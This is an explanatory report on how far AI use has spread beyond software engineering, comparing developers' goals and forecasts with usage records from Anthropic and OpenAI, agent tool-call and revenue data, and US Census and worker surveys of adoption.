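# The gap between AI developers' aim of economy-wide use and adoption concentrated in software engineering

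## What have AI developers promised, and what would broad diffusion look like?

General-purpose AI models answer questions, write text and program computers, and AI companies sell them for nearly every kind of work. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, compares the technology to electricity. So far, software developers have adopted it much more extensively than people in other occupations. They hand whole pieces of work to AI systems and leave them running, sometimes for hours, while people in other jobs mostly use AI more lightly. Whether that unevenness counts as a failure depends on what the AI companies promised, and they have made two quite different kinds of promise.

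Some of AI developers' statements are goals, such as that AI should benefit everyone and reach the whole economy. Others are forecasts that AI will do most office or factory work by some date. A forecast can turn out to be wrong, but no survey can refute a goal, which has no deadline. Executives often state both in the same interview, and mistaking one for the other causes a good deal of confusion.

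### The goals

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that excelled only at programming would not meet that definition, so breadth was part of the aim from the start.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has restated the goal more than once in 2026. In April, he wrote in *Our principles* of putting general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible" (Altman, 2026). In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) named three aims in *Built for broad benefit*: an automated AI researcher, faster economic growth with widely shared gains, and "a personal AGI" for everyone on Earth. They also wrote, "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want." By that standard, an economy would be a success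 if accountants, nurses and builders all worked with AI but none of them handed all their work over to it.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a similar aim. In *What will our economic future look like?*, a set of economic scenarios from September 2026, it commits to a transition that is "beneficial for society, including workers".

Developers also need customers. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that AI would prove to be a speculative bubble unless its benefits were "much more evenly spread" across industries and countries, according to Data Centre Review's *Microsoft chief admits AI boom could become a bubble without wider adoption*. OpenAI dropped all safety language from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit business, Gioino (2026) noted in Fortune, but it kept the promise to benefit all of humanity.

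### The forecasts

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known forecast. In an interview published in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* on 28 May 2025, he said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Companies at the time used AI mainly to help people do their jobs, but Amodei expected them to shift towards having AI do the jobs in "as little as a couple of years or less". Nobody can yet call the forecast wrong, because the five years run until May 2030 and he said only that this could happen.

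In February 2026, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told the Financial Times that most tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff would be "fully automated by an AI within the next 12 to 18 months", which means between February and August 2027. The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* gives the statement in full. Suleyman also predicted human-level performance on most professional tasks. That is a separate claim, because a model could reach that level on schedule while law firms carried on much as before.

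In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta would probably have an AI within the year that could work as a mid-level software engineer. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) makes a much broader prediction of "double-digit GDP growth", but gives no date for it.

Most of this concerns work at a computer. The boldest statements about factories come from companies that sell robots or the chips that run them. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the Computex trade show in June 2024 that all factories would become robotic, without saying when. Elon Musk gave dates, writing in July 2024 that Tesla would have useful humanoid robots for its own use in 2025 and, he hoped, high production for other companies in 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was less specific, telling The Guardian in August 2025 that AI's impact could be ten times that of the Industrial Revolution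 and perhaps ten times as fast. Anthropic's economists left highly capable robots out of their scenarios, so those scenarios are a poor guide to manufacturing.

### The revisions, and who gains from them

On 26 May 2026, Altman said in an interview for Commonwealth Bank's *We try to think out loud* (2026) that OpenAI had been roughly right about the technology but "pretty wrong on the social and economic implications". He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then than it had, and no longer foresaw a "jobs apocalypse", according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) contrasted his view with that of Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, who spoke that same week of "a real possibility" that AI would displace human labour on a very large scale.

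Amodei's position has moved back and forth. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reported that by May Amodei was citing the Jevons paradox, the 19th-century observation that more efficient steam engines raised total coal consumption because they made coal power cheaper. The argument is that if AI takes over 90% of a job, people spend all their time on the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. But the same number of people keep their jobs only if customers want roughly ten times as much of the product. Amodei himself said that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies, which leaves less time for demand to grow. In June he wrote that there was still "a decent possibility" of significant and enduring job loss, although Anthropic's head of economics,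 Peter McCrory, wrote in July that he saw no significant effect on the US labour market so far.

Commercial interest could explain almost any of these positions, so it is a weak reason to believe or dismiss them, and records of what people do with AI are better evidence. A frightening forecast advertises a powerful product, and Amodei has acknowledged that critics accuse him of hype. A reassuring forecast can also serve a company's interests. Business Chief's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs Reverse Stance on AI Layoffs* ties the gentler tone of 2026 to the companies' planned share listings, and Lichtenberg suggests that Amodei may have either changed his mind or found the old message too politically damaging.

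In his January essay, as summarised in Ojha's *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Amodei accepts that cautious companies give workers some time, but argues that they only delay the result. He predicts that start-ups will help established firms use AI, and will replace them where that fails. If Amodei is right, light use among accountants in 2026 is a poor guide to use in 2030. His argument also implies that we should be able to observe AI-heavy newcomers taking business from slower rivals in accounting or law, as well as in software.

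### The capability overhang

OpenAI has defined "capability overhang" in two ways. *AI for self empowerment* defines it as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), from the same month, defines it as the gap between what the tools can do and how typical users use them. The second gap can narrow without the first narrowing, because heavy use can produce little value.

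OpenAI measured the overhang by counting reasoning tokens, the words or parts of words a model generates while working towards an answer. Among subscribers to the same plan, ChatGPT Plus, a user at the 95th percentile consumed seven times as many as the median user. OpenAI's own employees averaged fifteen times as many as the typical subscriber. These figures show that use is very unequal, but they don't measure how much useful work goes undone, because they compare users with one another rather than with the limit of the technology, as OpenAI concedes in a footnote. They also leave out the free plan and most professional programming, which happens in other products.

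Commentators disagree about whether users or the product are to blame for the overhang. Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, said in February 2026 that workers give AI tasks that are too small, treating it as a search engine, or far too big (Semafor, *AI's challenge is not the tech, but the user*, 2026). The technology analyst Evans, in *How will OpenAI compete?*, suspects that talk of a gap is a way to avoid admitting that the product does not yet meet a clear need. He argues that if 80% of users open ChatGPT a couple of times a week at most, it has not changed their lives. Training would help to separate these explanations. If Chatterji is right, people who learn to use the tools should keep using them heavily, whereas if Evans is right, many would go back to asking a question or two a week.

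Altman told Commonwealth Bank that economic adoption was "still very early", and in the same conversation called the uptake of AI coding tools one of the fastest serious adoptions of a technology by large companies he had ever seen.

### The terms

"Adoption" in particular gets used for several different things, and much of the argument about AI's reach comes from mixing them up.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
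|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Whether a person or firm uses AI at all in a stated period | An accountant who asks a chatbot one question in March is an adopter for March |
| Intensity | How much an adopter uses AI, in messages, tokens, hours or tasks | A programmer runs AI for six hours a day; the accountant uses it for two minutes a month |
| Diffusion | The spread of a technology across firms, occupations and tasks, in both adoption and intensity | AI moves from a bank's programmers to its loan officers, and from their emails to their credit checks |
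| Exposure | An estimate of the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them | AI could draft most of a paralegal's letters, even at a firm that bans it |
| Agent | An AI system that carries out a task of several steps with tools, instead of only answering in conversation | It finds the unpaid invoices, writes the reminders and updates the ledger |
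| Augmentation | Doing a task together with AI | A nurse drafts discharge instructions with AI's help |
| Automation | Handing a whole task to AI | AI charts a patient's vital signs |

The nurse example comes from Anthropic's scenarios, where the economists treat every job as a bundle of tasks. AI may automate some of a nurse's tasks and augment others, but it cannot bathe a patient. Automating tasks is therefore not the same as eliminating jobs. Suleyman's forecast was about tasks and Amodei's was about jobs, so either could come true without the other.

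People often mistake exposure, which describes what AI could do, for actual use. Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace*, reported that Anthropic's researchers compared the two and found that actual use is a fraction of what AI could do.

### What broad diffusion would look like

AI can diffuse broadly without everyone using it equally or for everything. In the middle one of Anthropic's three scenarios, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, and the economy grows at twice its normal rate even though people still do most knowledge-work tasks without AI. What matters is where AI's capability goes unused, and there are three places to look.

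An access gap exists where people cannot get the tools. Many people have basic access. OpenAI reported more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in January 2026 and 1.2 billion in September, many of them on a free plan. But an office worker who wants an agent to handle invoices also needs a licence, the employer's permission and a connection to the company's files. The gap is large if many workers lack these and their use jumps soon after they get them, and small if workers have the tools but don't use them. Some workers do leave available tools unused. Among active users of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large companies, 19% had never tried data analysis and 14% had never used a reasoning model. Those figures cover only people whose employers had already paid, so they don't show how many others are waiting for access.

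A use gap concerns who uses AI and how much. Consider an insurer with 1,000 employees, 50 of them programmers. Everyone has a licence, and 700 people use AI in a given month, so adoption is 70%. If the programmers account for half of all hours of AI use, their concentration ratio, the share of AI use divided by the share of employment, is 50% over 5%, or 10. A staff survey would correctly show that AI use is widespread, and usage records would correctly show that it is concentrated among programmers. The gap between occupations is small if people whose work is similarly exposed to AI use it for similar amounts of time, and large if accountants and lawyers adopt it nearly as often as programmers but use it for a small fraction of the hours. Roofers are a poor comparison because little of their work is exposed.

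A handover gap is about how much work people give to AI entirely. Agents matter most here because they can run for minutes or hours without a person stepping in. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) estimates that by May 2026, about a quarter of sampled individual users of Codex, the company's coding agent, had made at least one request for work that would take a person more than eight hours. A user needed only one such request to be counted, and an AI model estimated the hours. Better evidence would show whether the agent finished the task, how much a person had to redo, and whether the firm now relies on the agent for that work every week. The gap is small if agents process insurance claims or close the monthly accounts while people check a sample, and large if programmers delegate a day's work at a time while everyone else asks for paragraphs to edit. Suleyman's forecast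 requires this gap to close by August 2027, but OpenAI could achieve its goal of a personal AGI for everyone with much of the gap remaining.

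## How much of recorded AI use is software work?

Anthropic and OpenAI have published summaries of their usage records since 2025. In those records, software work ranges from about 4% of messages in the consumer version of ChatGPT to about half of the actions that agents take through Anthropic's API, which other companies' programs use to call its models. The share depends on whether people are chatting with AI or giving work to an agent, and on which company's customers the records cover.

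### How Anthropic sorts conversations into occupations

The most detailed series is the Anthropic Economic Index, which sorts Claude use by occupation. The March 2026 edition, *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), draws on a random sample of a million conversations from 5 to 12 February, taken from the Claude.ai chat website and Anthropic's API. A Claude model reads each conversation and matches it to an entry in O*NET, the US government's list of the tasks that make up each occupation. Anthropic's researchers see only the totals.

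O*NET's task entries are very specific. For example, calculating the moisture or salt content of a food product is listed only for food science technicians. Official statistics sort the occupations into 22 major groups. The relevant one here is "computer and mathematical", which is mostly software developers and other computing staff but also includes statisticians and actuaries. If 350,000 of a million conversations match tasks from that group, its share is 35%.

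The index therefore measures kinds of work, regardless of who does it. An accountant who asks Claude to write a script adds to software's share. Users' jobs can differ greatly from the tasks they use Claude for. In spring 2026, Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 regular users and linked their answers to their usage. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions.

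Leisure use also gets matched to occupations and their wages, although people aren't paid for it. In early 2026, more people asked Claude about sports results, product comparisons and home maintenance. Partly for that reason, the average US wage for the tasks on Claude.ai fell from $49.30 to $47.90 an hour.

The API sample also leaves out customers who use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services, and the classifier makes mistakes.

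### Claude from early 2025 to mid-2026

In the index's first edition, published in February 2025, computer and mathematical tasks made up 37% of Claude.ai conversations. The share peaked at 40% in March 2025, according to a timeline by FAUN.dev, a news site for software developers, and was 35% in February 2026. Anthropic had switched to a newer list of occupations by then, so we can't tell exactly how much of the fall was real. In the June 2026 edition, the share was roughly 30%.

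These occupations account for 4% of US employment, so their concentration ratio in June was about 7.5 (30% of sessions divided by 4% of employment). Management accounted for 4% of sessions and 7% of employment, a ratio of about 0.6. Both ratios are rough because the sessions come from Claude users worldwide, while the employment figures cover only the US.

The decline on Claude.ai reflects programmers moving to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which shows up in the API records. Anthropic reported that between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computer and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% in the API. The move matters because people tend to hand over whole tasks in the API. When Anthropic first published API data, in September 2025, 77% of that use was automation.

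Another way to measure breadth is to add up the ten most common tasks. On Claude.ai, they made up 21% of conversations in January 2025, 24% in November and 19% in February 2026. A fall of five percentage points in three months looks like diffusion, but there are several less exciting explanations:

- Some coding had moved to the API.
- Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, partly because students in many countries were on holiday.
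- Personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic was running Super Bowl advertisements at the time, which brought in many first-time users.

The last two figures rely on the distinction between work, personal use and coursework that Anthropic (2026) introduced in *Economic primitives*, the January edition. All three changes could have happened even if no lawyer or accountant did more work with Claude.

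Some office work did grow as a share of use. Management tasks, such as preparing investment memos, rose from 3% to 5% of Claude.ai conversations, and the shares of sales outreach and automated trading in the API at least doubled in three months. But API use as a whole became more concentrated, with the top ten tasks rising from 28% of traffic in August 2025 to 33% in February. These figures probably understate the increase in concentration, because Claude Code breaks a programming job into many small requests, which the classifier assigns to different tasks.

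People have used Claude for at least some work in a wide range of occupations. By February 2026, about 49% of jobs had at least a quarter of their tasks appear in the records at least once, a share that had barely changed since November. This measures adoption more than intensity, since a task that people rarely bring to Claude counts as much as one they bring constantly. Newer users also brought lighter work. The tasks most typical of long-standing users included AI research and managing code, while those most typical of newcomers included writing haikus and choosing food for a party.

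For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic also classified what each conversation produced. This covered ordinary chat and Cowork, its agent for office work, but not Claude Code. Code and other technical work made up about a sixth of conversations. Written products such as reports and presentations made up about a third, as did conversational answers such as explanations and advice. The technical share may be so much lower than 30% partly because the two classifications treat some conversations differently. If Claude explains why a program keeps crashing, the task belongs to software but the product is an explanation.

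Conversations also differ in size, which a count of them doesn't measure. A typical work conversation about building an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median, and a typical explanation used about a fifth as many, so building an app took at least fifteen times as much text and reasoning as explaining something. Software's share of Claude's computing is therefore probably well above its share of conversations.

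### ChatGPT at home and at work

In ChatGPT's consumer records, by contrast, computer programming made up just 4.2% of messages, while practical guidance, looking for information and writing together made up nearly 80%. These figures come from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025), which used an automated classifier on a sample of messages from the free and paid consumer plans.

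People were sending ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, so 4.2% of them would be roughly 750 million messages a week about programming. It's quite possible that more people were discussing code with ChatGPT than with Claude, even though code made up a far larger share of Claude's recorded use.

Technical help, the broader category that includes programming, fell from about 12% of consumer ChatGPT messages in July 2024 to about 5% a year later. One explanation the researchers offered was that programmers had moved to the API and coding agents. Anthropic's records show the same shift, which makes the explanation more convincing. The shift is also making chat records a worse guide to how programmers use AI, because the heaviest use happens elsewhere.

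Most consumer messages have nothing to do with work, so company accounts are a better comparison for office jobs. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines ChatGPT Enterprise use at each organisation six months after it signed up, to avoid comparing experienced customers with new ones. A classifier put each of 8.7 million messages from 973 organisations between late October 2025 and March 2026 into one of 60 categories.

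The researchers measured each category by the share of active users who did it at least once in a week and by its share of all messages. More than half of active users used ChatGPT for documentation or technical writing, and nearly half used it for what the researchers call technical digital work. Many also used it to draft messages, look up facts, plan, analyse data, or work on legal and financial questions. Message volume was more concentrated, and documentation, technical digital work and drafting messages made up large shares of it. Legal and financial questions took up relatively few messages, though many users worked on them.

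The closest match to "technical digital work" in the researchers' list of categories is a type of how-to guidance rather than programming, and would presumably include a question about setting up a spreadsheet. Programming has four separate categories, for creating, debugging, modifying and explaining code. This split makes each one less likely to rank near the top, so a ranking of categories is a poor measure of how much programming goes on.

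Job titles give a clearer picture. The researchers had them for a larger group of 1,764 organisations, going back to mid-2024. At the average firm, engineers and other technical staff made up about 11% of weekly active users. Executives, founders and partners made up 9%, finance and marketing staff about 5% each, and sales staff about 4%. The researchers didn't know how many people each firm employed in each role, so these shares don't show whether engineers were over-represented among users, and they would not be if they also made up 11% of the workforce.

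Analysts and marketing staff sent more messages than the average active user at their firms, while executives sent fewer. Engineers did not stand out as heavy users. Early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than their average colleague. Tasks varied by industry, with financial questions most common in finance and insurance, but most messages in every industry were for similar tasks.

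Among US public companies, ChatGPT Enterprise customers were much larger than other firms, with a median of 2,934 employees compared with 424. The number of tokens that ChatGPT Enterprise produced rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about fourfold among firms that were already customers in June 2025.

The study covers very little agent work. Employees at these firms could use the coding agent Codex, but ordinary ChatGPT produced the overwhelming majority of the tokens, and OpenAI's researchers studied Codex separately. The study also leaves out rival products and any programs that firms had built on the API. A programmer who spent all day in Claude Code and asked ChatGPT one question a week would count as a light user. Chatterji and colleagues have good evidence that conversation with AI has spread across office jobs at large firms, but their data can't show who uses AI most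 overall.

### What agents do

An AI agent acts through tools, which are programs that let it do things such as run code, search a database or send an email. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, or single uses of a tool, from the company's public API. Claude classified each call by field of work. Software engineering accounted for 49.7% of the calls, and back-office automation, the next largest field, for about 9%.

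SaaStr, a publication about the software business, lists sales at 4.3%, finance at 4.0% and legal work at 0.9%. It argues that agents nevertheless work in these fields, and cites a figure that 86% of sales teams using AI report a positive return within a year. That may be true of those teams, but they had already chosen to use AI, so we can't infer from their success how many others will adopt it or how much work they will hand over.

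Counting tool calls makes software's share of AI use look larger than counting finished jobs would. An agent might make thirty calls to edit and test a file while fixing one bug, but only two or three to book a restaurant table. Anthropic acknowledges this bias, but it could not group the calls into jobs because it sees API requests one at a time and can't reliably tell which belong together. Some calls may also have come from tests rather than real use. For example, an agent that appeared to be trading cryptocurrency could have been running in a simulation.

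Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, collected 177,436 tools that developers had published for AI agents to use and matched them to O*NET tasks. Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads, so the average software tool got about four times as many downloads as the average tool for other work. Developers had built tens of thousands of tools for other kinds of work, but there was much less demand for them.

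This evidence is also biased towards software, because programmers are used to publishing their tools for anyone to download, whereas a bank that connects an agent to its loan system will keep the connection private. And a download doesn't show that anyone used the tool. Still, the Institute's data cover tools for agents built on any company's models, so the concentration in Anthropic's records is less likely to be just a result of Claude's popularity with programmers.

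Even programmers don't usually leave agents alone for long. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted, and found a median of around 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they seem to have switched from approving every step to watching and stepping in. Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more independence than people were giving them. This gap remained in early 2026 even in software, where people were delegating most.

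Cowork is an exception, an agent that people mostly use for work other than software. Half of its use is administrative processes and text work, such as generating reports and building checklists, according to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork's biggest use case is the mundane office work*. Software makes up only a small share, since developers have Claude Code. This shows that agents can do ordinary office work and that some people want them to, but not how much of this work there is compared with coding, because a product designed for office tasks will mostly attract people who have them.

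The table compares the main records. The shares count different things, so the differences between rows are only a rough guide.

| Record | Type of use | Period | What it counts | Software's place in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, consumer plans | Conversation | 2024–2025 | Messages | 4.2% |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Mostly conversation | Mid-2024 to March 2026 | Weekly active users at the average firm | Engineers and technical staff about 11% |
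| Claude.ai | Conversation | February 2026 | Conversations, by task | 35% |
| Claude chat and Cowork | Conversation and office agent | Spring 2026 | Conversations, by what they produced | About a sixth |
| Claude API | Agents | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Tool calls | 49.7% |
| Published agent tools | Agents | To early 2026 | Tools | 67% |
| Published agent tools | Agents | To early 2026 | Downloads | 90% |

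In these records, agent work is more concentrated in software than conversation is, although Claude.ai conversations also lean heavily towards it. Software accounts for 35% of Claude.ai conversations and about 50% of tool calls by Anthropic's agents. Claude.ai's share is closer to the agents' share than to consumer ChatGPT's, so comparing ChatGPT conversations with Anthropic's agents would exaggerate the difference between conversation and agent work.

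For the same task, how much people delegate also depends on the product they use. Anthropic compared blog posts and articles written with Claude Code with those written in chat or Cowork. The median chat or Cowork conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single instruction. People who choose a coding agent to write a blog post are probably unusual, so the product may not explain the whole difference. But some people are clearly willing to delegate writing in full, and most people who use AI to write still do it in stages.

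### What customers pay for

Revenue is a check on these counts because it shows what customers will pay for. It also gives more weight to heavy users, since API customers pay by the token.

When Anthropic (2026) announced a $30 billion funding round in February 2026, it said that Claude Code's run-rate revenue, which is a recent period's sales scaled up to a full year, had passed $2.5 billion. That was more than double the level about six weeks earlier. Anthropic's total run rate that month was $14 billion, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026), so Claude Code accounted for about 18% of it.

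Software's share of revenue was probably higher than that. Other companies sell coding tools that run on Claude, and what they pay for the API counts towards the $14 billion but not the $2.5 billion. The $2.5 billion also leaves out what programmers pay to write code in the ordinary chat product. A little of Claude Code's revenue comes from other uses, such as those blog posts, but this is unlikely to offset the coding revenue left out.

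The February split may be well out of date because Anthropic has grown so fast since then. Fortune (2026) reported preliminary figures showing revenue of more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $787 million a year earlier, and named coding among the tasks that had attracted professional customers. Anthropic's total run rate had passed $47 billion by late May. To keep its 18% share, Claude Code would have needed a run rate of more than $8 billion by then, over three times its February level.

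## How widely have other firms and workers adopted AI?

By November 2026, a quarter of US firms used AI, and in May 45% of US workers used generative AI, which produces text or images, in their jobs. These figures come from surveys, which include people and firms that don't use AI. An AI company's usage records cover only its own customers, so they can't show how many accountants, for example, don't use AI. The surveys show that adoption extends far beyond software, but most firms still report not using AI, and in most occupations fewer than half of workers use it.

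### How the Census Bureau counts firms

The main source on US firms is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which covers nonfarm businesses with employees. Each year the Bureau draws a sample of about 1.2 million businesses and divides it into six groups. It surveys one group every two weeks, so each business answers once every twelve weeks. The Bureau asks whether the business used AI in the previous two weeks, so a firm that last used it a month ago doesn't count as an adopter.

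The Bureau has changed the wording twice. From September 2023, it asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services". Under that wording, an architect who used AI to draft emails but not to design houses would not have counted. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share of firms answering yes rose from 3.7% to about 10% by late 2025.

On 17 November 2025, the Bureau began asking whether a firm used AI in "any of its business functions". In the first results, 17.3% of firms said they did, according to the think tank EIG. Because the question changed, joining the two series would falsely show a boom in adoption. The jump suggests that roughly four in ten of the firms that use AI don't think of it as part of producing what they sell.

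Adoption has grown steadily under the new wording. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% of firms used AI and 20% to 23% expected to be using it within six months, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Actual use slightly exceeded those expectations, reaching 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, the consultancy Kent Applied's tabulation of each Census release. The Bureau had switched to a new sample of businesses in late July, as it does every year, but the rate barely changed then, so the new sample is unlikely to explain the rise.

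The Bureau changed the wording a second time on 19 October 2026. Because of an executive order, it now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains that this used to be called AI, as Willison (2026) describes in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. The new examples mention marketing, coding and customer service, which could remind some firms of uses they would otherwise leave out. Any effect looks small so far. The rate was 24.2% in the first survey with the new wording and 25.0% in the next, which covered the two weeks to 1 November.

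About one business in ten responds to the survey, and we don't know whether those that respond are keener on AI than the rest. In late 2025, 10–11% of respondents said they didn't know whether their firm used AI.

### Adoption by size and sector

An AI adoption rate that counts every firm equally mostly describes small businesses. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9% with at least 250 employees account for more than half of all employment, according to a Federal Reserve note by Allen (2026), *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*.

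Large firms are more likely to use AI. Willison averaged the six surveys up to early October 2026 and found an adoption rate of 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees, up from around 30% in February. The rate was 33.5% among firms with 100 to 249 employees, and between 21% and 24% in every group below 50 employees. The smallest firms, with one to four employees, were slightly ahead of those with five to nineteen, possibly because young firms, which tend to be small, are active users of AI. Large firms qualify as adopters more easily, since a single use in one department is enough.

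An employment-weighted rate counts each firm in proportion to its workers, so the many tiny firms have less effect on the result. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) calculated one from extra questions about AI that the Bureau asked between November 2025 and February 2026. About 117,000 businesses responded. The paper found that 18% of firms used AI and that these firms employed 32% of workers.

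The 32% is the share of workers whose firms used AI, not the share who used it themselves. Suppose an economy has nine shops with 10 workers each and a bank with 910. If only the bank uses AI, the adoption rate is 10% of firms but 91% when weighted by employment, and it would still be 91% if only one person at the bank used AI.

AI adoption varies about as much by sector as by firm size. In the survey that closed on 3 May 2026, the adoption rate was 39.7% in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and around 14% in retail, compared with 19.8% nationally. Professional services were also well above average, at about 33% at the end of 2025.

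Two of these sectors contain many software companies. Information includes software publishers as well as broadcasters and telephone companies, and professional services include computer services firms as well as lawyers and accountants. So health care is a better test of whether AI has spread beyond software. In the two weeks to 4 October, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI, three percentage points above the national rate. But nursing and residential care homes used it at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services.

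### What firms use it for

Banks and hospitals employ programmers too, so a sector's adoption rate doesn't show what its firms use AI for. The Bureau's extra questions covered 15 business functions. Among firms that used AI, 52% used it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development, and 41% in IT. Distribution, production and sourcing were among the least common uses.

About 9% of all US firms used AI in sales and marketing, compared with about 7% in IT. Among firms that had adopted AI, 59% reported no use in IT. This suggests that firms don't use AI mainly for software work.

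However, this ranking reflects how many firms use AI for each function, not how much they use it, so software could still account for most of the use. Almost every firm has to sell something, but many restaurants and plumbers have no IT staff, so fewer firms could have chosen IT. A florist who asks a chatbot for a slogan every two weeks adds as much to the marketing figure as a software company whose agents write code all night adds to the IT figure. The categories are also imprecise. IT includes keeping networks running as well as writing programs, and some firms may record the software they develop under research and development, which is a separate function. The ranking is good evidence that firms have found uses for AI outside software, but very weak evidence of where most of the AI work happens.

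Most adopters use AI for only a few things. Of the firms that used it, 57% used it in three or fewer of the 15 functions. Bonney and colleagues also asked what employees did with AI. Writing and editing was the most common use of generative AI, at 85%, followed by searching for information or technical help at 50% and analysing documents at 47%. About two-thirds of firms used it for three or fewer kinds of task.

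Employees used AI for their work at 23% of firms, while 18% of firms reported using it in a business function. Some people evidently use AI at firms that don't consider themselves users. Other firms report using AI in a business function even though their employees don't use it for their work, presumably because it runs inside a system that no employee consults directly.

Few firms reported handing much work over to AI. Two-thirds of users said AI only augmented tasks. Among firms that had replaced some tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number.

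### Why other surveys give higher figures

Estimates of US AI adoption from surveys in the same few months range from 18% to 78%, partly because the surveys count different things. Respondents to the Real-Time Population Survey are individuals, while respondents to the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty are executives.

| Survey, late 2025 | What the figure counts | Rate |
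|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Firms that used AI in the last two weeks | 18% |
| Census Bureau, employment-weighted | Share of workers employed at those firms | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Share of workers at firms that use large language models | 54% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Share of workers at firms that use any AI | 78% |

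Allen thinks most of the variation comes from whom the surveys sample and whether they count firms or workers. But the Census Bureau's employment-weighted figure, published a month after Allen's note, shows that weighting raises the rate only from 18% to 32%, which is less than a quarter of the way to 78%.

The rest probably has to do with the questions and the people answering them. Allen suggests that businesses may still think the Census question is about substantial use, since the Bureau originally designed it that way. Executives may know more about their firms, but they may also feel pressure to say they use AI.

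The Census figures for large firms look low. Only 50–60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance reported using AI, and it seems unlikely that four in ten of them used none for two weeks. But the 78% figure is a poor measure of how many people use AI, because it counts everyone at a firm that uses it anywhere. Surveys of workers are a better way to measure that.

### Asking workers about their own tasks

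Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked workers which parts of their jobs they do with AI. They used the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64, and combined four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, with nearly 14,000 workers in total.

The government's O*NET database lists roughly 2,000 detailed work activities, too many for a worker to go through. So the researchers asked for each person's occupation, then showed them the ten activities that O*NET's ratings suggest are most important for it. Respondents ticked the activities they did in their own job, 4.7 on average. Those who used AI at work then ticked the ones it regularly helped them with.

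This produces two adoption rates. The rate for an occupation is the share of its workers who use AI for any part of their job. The rate for a task is the share of people doing that task who use AI for it. For example, the researchers found that about 61% of people who prepare research reports use AI to do so.

The survey's paid online respondents may be more comfortable with technology than their colleagues, although the researchers found that ChatGPT use among them was close to that in a survey that sampled people by home address. Respondents may also overlook AI built into other software, such as automatic writing suggestions, so the researchers regard the survey's figures as a lower bound. The survey also limited each occupation to ten tasks, which leaves out a meaningful share of what people do.

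### Widespread but shallow

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a summary by the same researchers published by Equitable Growth, reports that the share of workers using generative AI at work rose from 33% in August 2024 to 45% in May 2026. The highest rates were in computing, with 87% among computer and information research scientists and 81% among computer programmers. But public relations specialists, personal financial advisers and chief executives (all 80%) were slightly ahead of software developers (79%). Rates were much lower among maids and housekeepers (11%), licensed practical nurses (10%) and animal caretakers (5%).

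Software developers were roughly twice as likely as the average worker to use AI at all, similar to many other professionals. The difference was much larger in Claude's usage records, where computing's concentration ratio was about 7.5.

Bick and colleagues describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". The share of workers who use AI is at least a fifth in more than 80% of occupations, but it exceeds half in only about 40% of occupations and exceeds 70% in only about 16%.

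Adoption is even lower for individual tasks. Fewer than 3% of tasks had adoption rates above 50% among the people who do them. The highest rates were 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information and for preparing research reports, while nobody reported using AI to drive a truck or present a menu to customers. So even in occupations where nearly everyone uses AI, people use it for different parts of the job.

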